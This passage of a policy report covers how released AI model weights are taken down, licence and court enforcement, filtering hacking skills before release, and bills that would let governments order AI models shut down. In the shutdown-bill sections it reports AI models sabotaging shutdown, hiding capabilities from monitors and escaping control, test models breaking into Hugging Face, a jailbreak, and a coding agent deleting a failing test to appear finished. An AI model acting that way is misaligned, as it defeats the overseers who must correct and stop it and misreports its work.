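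On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the addition needed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the committee's version extended the original deadline for basic checks from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law. Huizenga's text also exempts chips inside the United States, so a foreign data centre would have to let American officials verify its hardware, while an American competitor would not.

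## What happens when released weights are taken down

Without a switch in the chips, anyone who wants to withdraw an open-weight model has to go through websites, cloud companies and courts. They usually start with a *takedown*, which removes a file from one site. Publishers and hubs have tried this with several well-known models since 2022.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent users send each other pieces of a file directly, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Other users put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and Meta filed takedown requests.

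In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. By the next day GitHub had processed the notice against the project and all its forks (copies made by other users), 403 projects in total. Meta's agent had reviewed only some of the forks but alleged that all or most of them infringed Meta's copyright. Because the network contained more than 100 projects, GitHub accepted that allegation as grounds to act against all of them.

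A single letter led to the removal of 403 pages in about a day. But llama-dl offered a download script, not the weights, and the BitTorrent link was already more than two weeks old. At the end of March, university researchers announced Vicuna, a chatbot built from LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get Meta's weights elsewhere.

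In June two US senators complained in a letter that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could use commercially. That gave Meta less reason to pursue the leaked copies and most users less reason to want them.

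### Four more withdrawals

Hugging Face had acted faster in June 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained GPT-4chan on several years of posts from 4chan's notoriously offensive politics board, then used it to post thousands of messages there. Within days of the model's release, Hugging Face restricted access to it and then blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, according to press reports, and copies later circulated elsewhere. It is unclear how soon the copies appeared or how many people used them.

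Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users who already had the files put them back on Hugging Face almost at once, as the model's licence allowed. Commercial hosts also offered the largest version, so people could use it without downloading anything. The withdrawal failed, but that may have done little harm, because the model might have passed the test.

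Runway, an AI video company, deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 and gave no reason. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their developers changed the address. The model remained easy to get because, within days, volunteers had set up a mirror (a duplicate page) on the same site.

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that Stable Diffusion's training data included images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the 1.5 model that lacked safeguards. Runway has not said whether the report influenced its decision to remove the model.

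The fourth case came in May 2025, when Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models that reproduce the appearance of real people, after pressure from payment companies. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), had counted nearly 35,000 of these small models available to the public, with almost 15 million downloads. About 96% depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images without consent.

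By July, 404 Media had found that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models that users had re-uploaded after Civitai removed them. The two counts don't match closely, but if they covered the same models, about one in seven would have reappeared within two months. Other copies may have gone to sites that nobody checked. Even an incomplete takedown can help the person a model depicts, because fewer strangers will come across the model.

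| Model | Who acted | When copies were available elsewhere | Use that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Unclear | Unmeasured |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, through notices to GitHub and Hugging Face | Before the GitHub notice | New models built from it |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Within about a day | Downloads and commercial hosting |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | Within days | Existing programs, once developers changed the address |
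| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | Within two months for more than 5,000 | Unmeasured |

These cases don't provide a value for c, the share of a model's use that the switch can reach. Estimating c would require measuring use before and after a takedown, including on private machines. The cases are also ones that attracted attention. Journalists have little reason to report on an obscure model that disappears from a hub and that nobody uploads again.

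### Finding the derivatives

To remove a model's derivatives, a hub first has to find them. It can search for pages that name the model as their parent, but uploaders supply that information themselves. It can also compare file fingerprints, but these identify only exact copies. Comparing the weights themselves can reveal similarities that suggest one model derives from another, but this takes far more computing on a site with millions of models.

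Derivatives of derivatives are even harder to trace. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two modifications removed from an original. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release in 2025.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain conclude that a model that passed its safety tests may have derivatives that would fail them, and that no mechanism exists to test those derivatives before people use them. The original publisher also doesn't know which tools others have connected the derivatives to.

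A hub has more control over the models it runs than over the copies people download. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that a hub offering online inference can monitor how people use it. For downloads, the hub can mainly act on the logged-in users who upload models, by warning them, suspending them or making their models harder to find. The report also considers having hubs review models before upload, but warns that this could make a hub responsible for what it hosts, as a publisher is.

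Withdrawing training data doesn't withdraw the models trained on it either. Books3 was a collection of 196,640 pirated books. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023. By then, developers had already trained LLaMA, BloombergGPT and other language models on it.

### What a licence can do

A licence still applies, at least on paper, to private copies that a takedown can't reach. Meta can terminate the Llama 3 licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model immediately, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. According to the same analysis, the licence doesn't specify whether a user first gets time to correct the breach, and courts in some countries might not enforce termination without notice.

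ConductAtlas thinks the duty to delete extends to derivatives, but users own the derivatives they make under the licence text that the security company CrowdStrike reproduces in its documentation. Both can be true, because a modified Llama still contains most of Meta's work. A company might own its changes but have no right to run the modified model. Similarly, Google's air-gapped customers have to delete versions they fine-tuned on their own data.

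A licence can also exclude people from the start. Llama 4's licence withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the clause. A European company could easily find a copy, but its lawyers would probably advise against using it.

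Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) forbid a list of harmful uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions. The RAIL for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but the weights contain no mechanism for doing either. The licence calls its copyright permission irrevocable, so in a dispute the licensor would have to argue that the forbidden use fell outside that permission.

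Most popular models come with no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow use for any purpose. A developer can publish a separate usage policy, but it conflicts with the licence, which often overrides it. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it on their documentation pages. WizardLM-2 had an Apache licence, which is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so Microsoft could delete the model's page but couldn't cancel users' right to share the model.

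It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all. American copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets the weights by repeated calculation. A developer could reply that people chose the data and designed the training, but American law doesn't grant copyright for effort or expense alone. European law separately protects investment in databases, but it is uncertain whether weights qualify.

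If copyright doesn't apply, a licence can still be a contract, but a contract binds only those who accept it. A company accepts the Llama licence when it clicks "agree" on Meta's website, but someone who got LLaMA through BitTorrent hasn't accepted any terms.

A takedown notice can work without anyone settling this question. American law gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains, without requiring them to judge the claim. The uploader can then object. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after an objection and then restores the material unless the owner sues. A publisher with a weak claim can therefore get a page removed quickly, but an uploader who objects can force it to sue or give up.

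Publishers have enforced their licences in only a few known cases. In May 2026 the Heretic Free Software Project removed its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that enforcement costs money. It also worries that strict licences may drive users to less restricted models, leaving the safest ones with fewer users and less investment.

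### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition images and the models built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

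Such orders suit a model that stays within one company or goes to a few known partners. The FTC can inspect records, question staff and impose penalties if the company keeps a copy. An order against the publisher of an open-weight model would cover the publisher's own copy in the same way. But an American injunction generally binds only the defendant and people who knowingly act with the defendant, so it wouldn't automatically bind someone who had already downloaded the file.

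Copyright owners have also asked courts to order the destruction of AI models, as The New York Times did in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which a court approved in July 2026, required the company to destroy the pirated book files but not its models.

Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can be an illegal copy of its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not, because they don't store the pictures used in training. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If a court applied the Munich reasoning to an open-weight model, everyone holding the weights could be liable, including companies that had followed the licence. Rights holders would then have a legal claim against people with private copies, but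 would still have to find them.

### Licence terms that disappear

Terminating a licence works best if people know which licence applies to them, and many don't. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected the licence labels of about 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into some 136,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, a permissive licence replaced the restrictive terms.

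A 2026 study followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. Licences written specifically for AI, including RAIL and Llama licences, carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has one of these licences. Of 321 applications that used it and declared a licence of their own, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a general drift towards more permissive licences from parent models to their derivatives. In some cases the parent forbade commercial use and the derivative allowed it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of the permissively labelled models it examined came with both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications.

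These figures don't measure how many people break the rules, because a developer may put a permissive licence on an application's code and still respect the model's terms, provided the application includes them. The 2026 study tracked licence labels, not the full legal text, and could follow only the 7% or so of Hugging Face models that declare their training data. The percentages might be quite different for the rest. But a developer who sees only "MIT" on an application has no reason to suspect that Meta could order the deletion of a model inside it.

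The missing terms weaken the publisher's control and can also harm the customer. A company that chose an open-weight model to avoid depending on a supplier may discover, after building a product on it, that its permission to use the model was not permanent. Checking the original model's licence takes much less work than replacing the model later.

### Can anyone recall released weights?

The claim that open weights "cannot be recalled" is true if a recall has to reach every copy. Britain's AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking capabilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

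In practice, the effect of a takedown depends a lot on the model's size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 4 gigabytes. It downloads in a little over five minutes at 100 megabits per second, a typical home speed, and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and would take 31 hours to download on the same connection. Holding its weights in memory would take at least 18 H100 chips, which would cost about $450,000 at the per-chip price given for Llama's eight. People may make compressed versions, but most users of the full model will probably rent it from a host.

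MacCarthy relies on this kind of dependence in his argument for banning dangerous open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he proposes making it illegal to offer models that fail a safety assessment. The big American cloud companies and model hubs such as Hugging Face would have to remove them. The models would then exist only underground, and ordinary companies would be about as unlikely to use them as stolen credit cards. He compares the ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments consider worthwhile even though some people break them.

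The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". A ban would therefore stop law-abiding Americans from downloading the model, but not wrongdoers abroad. A model as large as Kimi K3 would take longer than minutes to download on a home connection, but a data centre with a connection 100 times faster could copy it in about 19 minutes. China also has its own hubs, including Alibaba's ModelScope, which needn't obey an American ban.

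MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are a problem and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child-abuse networks and online scams. But he is too confident that a wrongdoer would have to go through a hub or a large cloud company. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and someone who downloaded a model before the ban could run it on their own machines. The comparison with guns also has limits, because police can confiscate a gun, but seizing one copy of a model leaves the others working.

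The ban could still be worthwhile, depending on who causes the harm. Suppose it reaches 90% of ordinary use but only 20% of deliberate misuse. The earlier example assumed a flaw that would do $1 billion of harm over 100 days, a two-day delay and no substitute models. In that case, the safety value would be $44.1 million a year if the harm came from ordinary use, such as the model writing insecure code for companies that trusted it, but only $9.8 million a year if it came from deliberate misuse. The 90% and 20% are invented, and nobody has good measurements of either.

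Failing to recall a particular model does less harm as the model ages. According to The Decoder, the British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a model that worries officials today may have several open competitors within a year. The old copies will still exist, but they will add less to what a wrongdoer could do without them. This does not reduce the harm that open models might do together.

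### Doing the safety work before release

A publisher that can't repair a model after release has more reason to find its faults first. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also emphasises safeguards before release because open weights are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

Another precaution is to release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Partnership on AI recommends starting with an API, but warns that the weights can leak if outsiders receive them, even under limited access. Meta approved researchers individually for access to LLaMA, for example, and the weights still leaked within a week.

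Moonshot AI opened its API for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That gave it up to 12 days in which it could still decide not to release them. This is long enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI recognised within about three days, but it might be too short to detect misuse that develops over several weeks.

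A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. The missing material was hard to teach the models even with extensive further training, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, so filtering is less useful against a person who has already found the right documents.

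Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot found that Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. The company identified two sources of this ability, which were security content in the general training data and security exercises in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

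It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
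| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the new version would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

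Moonshot justifies the release by saying that open weights shouldn't extend the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Özcan and colleagues criticised OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss for relying on the same kind of standard, which moves because each new closed model would permit a more capable open one. DeepSeek's model scores higher, so an attacker could use it instead, and Moonshot's cuts may prevent little harm unless its competitors make similar ones.

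Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as those checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The cuts presumably made the model somewhat less useful to defenders too, because confirming that a flaw is dangerous often requires showing how to exploit it.

All four scores come from Moonshot's internal test. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can check how well the filtered model hacks, but outsiders can't measure the effect of the filtering without the unfiltered version. Moonshot could let a testing institute examine that version on Moonshot's servers, allowing an independent comparison without distributing another copy.

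## Who may order an AI system shut down: laws and bills

Governments have so far stopped AI models mainly through informal pressure or with laws written for other purposes, such as export controls. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a power designed for AI, and several bills in Congress would create one in the United States. The laws and bills are fairly clear about who may give an order but less clear about which copies of a model it would cover.

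### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of homeland security would have to write rules for companies with large models. Each company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

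To count, a model must have been developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must also offer it to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The first threshold would exclude some well-known models. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If cloud prices fall, even larger models will cost less than $100 million to train, though the secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

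The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
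- The model escaped control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check that compliance.

A company that objected could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and the petition would count as refused if no decision came by then. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

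Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so even the smaller fine could exceed that income.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

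### Whether the bill covers the events behind it

Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind two recent incidents: the break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing, and the government's use of export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text does not fit either incident well.

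The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so Tom's Hardware concluded in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that an identical event would apparently not trigger the power.

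The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. This is reasonable, but the bill neither defines "other structured testing" nor requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The research model behind most of the break-in raises a further difficulty, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers and had earned nothing from it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described the bill as giving the department authority over incidents like this one, but the bill would need different wording to do that reliably.

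The Fable 5 case is also hard to fit under the bill, because nobody had died from the jailbreak and the model had not pursued a goal of its own. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only among the factors the secretary is to consider when writing the rules, and an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened.

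Fable 5 might also have fallen outside the bill because Anthropic released it in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new model could not meet the $500 million test until the January after its release at the earliest. Congress probably meant to count a company's earlier models as well, but stating that in the bill would be safer.

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that gives dangerous chemical instructions, is large enough and earns enough to qualify. The secretary could order a shutdown after ten people had died, but not on the Friday when the provider discovers the flaw, because nobody has been hurt yet and answering a user's question is not obviously a loss of control.

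The same definitions could cover some trivial events. A coding agent that deleted a failing test to make its work look finished might count as pursuing an unintended goal, and under the bill an event can be a loss of control without causing any harm. The secretary would still have to choose a proportionate response, which should rule out a full shutdown. But companies that read the definition broadly would have to report many small faults, each within 15 days.

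### Which copies a company would have to control

A publisher that only offers weights for download would probably fall outside the bill, because a download is not a hosted service and does not seem to be a "similar mechanism" when the user keeps the model. The bill also exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and companies that earn less than $500 million from the model.

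The bill could cover a company like Moonshot, which publishes weights and also sells access through an API, if the company earned enough. An order would be harder to enforce against a Chinese company than against an American cloud host. The bill doesn't require a covered company to have trained the model, so if AWS earned $500 million from renting out a sufficiently large open-weight model, AWS would need an off switch for its own copy.

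The text is ambiguous about companies that sell access to a model and also publish its weights. They would have to be able to "shut down such technology", with no exception for copies on other people's machines. Companies cannot shut down those copies, so under a literal reading a large company could comply only by keeping its biggest models closed. A narrower reading would cover only the company's own servers. The secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, so officials could end up settling the question.

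Google's air-gapped Gemini raises a similar problem. Sending an operator to stop the machine by hand might satisfy the rule, but the bill doesn't specify how quickly a company must be able to act.

California's legislature had already addressed copies outside a developer's control in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the model's training and shutting down any copies and derivatives the developer controlled. Developers of open models had feared that an earlier draft would make them responsible for everyone's copies, but under the final wording they could comply by turning off their own machines.

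SB 1047 would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources used by any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped some copies that the developer couldn't reach, but a customer renting eight chips to run Llama would have fallen far below that threshold.

No California agency could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law. Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 has the same weakness. California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires safety plans and incident reports but has no shutdown duty.

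### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This is worded as a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can act before anyone is hurt. It can require safety improvements only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole Union. Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence before accepting a withdrawal or recall.

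The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) but not separately for models. A withdrawal is a measure meant to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is a measure meant to return the product to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. For Heron, a withdrawal would presumably end new sales and downloads in the EU, while a recall would extend to the phones and the factory. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, a publisher of open weights might comply by doing everything it could, even if private copies kept running, though no court has decided this.

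The Act exempts open-source publishers from preparing the technical documentation that other providers must keep for regulators and for companies building on the model. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many. The power to order a withdrawal has no open-source exception, so it covers publishers that the American bill would probably miss.

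European regulators also have some power over businesses that use a model. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI product that presents a risk, regardless of who made the model inside it. They can so more easily act against a bank running Heron on its own servers than against an anonymous person running it on a laptop.

The European procedure is slower than the American proposals. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises instead of ordering a withdrawal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten this in an emergency. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission, too, could have difficulty dealing with an escape like the one at OpenAI.

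### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Heron could qualify before anyone was harmed if its instructions were good enough for a mass poisoning and weren't already publicly available.

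The July text applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for copying, so the secretary could stop a company from publishing weights. An order could also cover development and internal use, which makes the bill a better fit for OpenAI's escaped research model. The secretary would still have to find a risk of catastrophe.

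An order would normally cover models that anyone made by modifying the original, and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and was working alone.

The bill has a detailed procedure, in which the secretary would start with a provisional order:

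1. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The order takes effect and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the application. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the current facts.

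Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. The hearing would be less independent than a trial because the secretary would choose the hearing officer. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similarly short shutdown could end before a judge could review it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay from the AI policy group Canary, welcomes the power over internal use but finds the warning system weak. Outside auditors would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, but only about five companies would need such auditors. The essay also criticises the bill's lack of investigative powers such as subpoenas. The AI Kill Switch Act includes subpoenas but lacks at least one provision found in this bill.

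| Text | Who may order a shutdown | Required grounds | Time limit | Copies held by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | None | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Only if the holder acts with the developer |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | None in Article 93 | Provider can be asked to recall them |
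| SB 1047, vetoed | A court, at the attorney general's request | Breach of the law | Up to the court | Outside the shutdown duty |

### The proposals of late 2026

Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The original would have prevented states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, but the revision would keep more protective state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

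Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced in December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Refusing approval before release would not disrupt existing customers and could prevent open weights from being released at all. But regulators can't anticipate every fault when they approve a model, so they would still need a way to deal with models already in use.

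The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would provide "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model's release.

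Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals but worry about its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The government could therefore have the power to stop a model before it had the evaluators to judge which models needed stopping.

### Whether a statute would make the power safer

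The best argument for a statute is how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June without one. The Center for American Progress questions how voluntary OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 was, citing a later report that the administration had given a "green light" for the full launch. When the government makes an informal request, the company has no order to appeal and outsiders have no official reasons to examine.

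The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring a report to Congress and providing an appeal. But it would not prevent officials from using export law again when they found the Act's conditions inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent that by making its procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

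Critics fear that a government would misuse the power. According to the headline of Charles's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would allow shutdowns "on a whim". This is an exaggeration, since the secretary could act only if there were a covered incident, and the response would have to be proportionate. But the Act defines losing control loosely, which would give an official who wants to act wide discretion. The order would also have no expiry date, so the company would have to persuade the secretary or a court to end it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to justify continuing an order.

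The power over individual accounts creates a less obvious risk. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, an emergency order could require such suspensions. Suspending one account could stop a poisoner without affecting hospitals, but a government could also use the power to target a journalist or a foreign company. The bill gives suspended users no appeal of their own.

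TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that suddenly losing a model could harm businesses, and recommends having a second system ready. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It doesn't expressly require the secretary to consider these factors again before issuing an order, when officials would know which hospitals and power companies were using the model.

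A narrower order can do less damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict specific users, purposes or access channels. In the earlier invented example, a sudden full shutdown would cost 1,000 customers $500 million in total. If only 5% of them needed Heron's chemical knowledge, blocking just that capability would cost $25 million. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows targeted suspensions, but its list of actions for an emergency order doesn't expressly include disabling a single capability. That measure appears only among the options the secretary must consider for the rules.

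Customers would have little say under either bill. A hospital that depended on Heron could not petition the homeland security secretary, and under the FRONTIER Act only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. Neither bill's emergency provisions would compensate customers, even if the order was a mistake.

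## How financial supervisors treat dependence on AI providers

Financial supervisors start with the risk to customers who depend on a supplier, which the shutdown bills mostly leave out. Supervisors in the EU and Britain require banks to plan for losing a supplier and have begun to oversee some of the largest suppliers directly.

### One model behind three vendors

*Concentration risk* is the danger that many organisations fail together because they rely on the same supplier. It can also build up unnoticed inside one bank. For example, a bank might buy fraud detection, a customer-service assistant and a tool for reading loan applications from three software vendors that all send their requests to the same hosted model. The bank's purchasing department would see only three contracts with unrelated companies.

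Suppose a bank uses three AI products that run on the same model, and each is out of action on 1% of days. If the products fail independently, the bank loses all three on the same day about once in a million days (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If every failure comes from the shared model, it loses all three on one day in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often. Replacing one vendor doesn't help if the new one uses the same model.

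Financial supervisors worry more when forty banks have bought from the same AI vendors than when only one has. Customers of a single bank that can't screen payments may be able to use an account elsewhere, but many people would have no working alternative if all forty banks lost screening at once.

### What EU law requires of a bank

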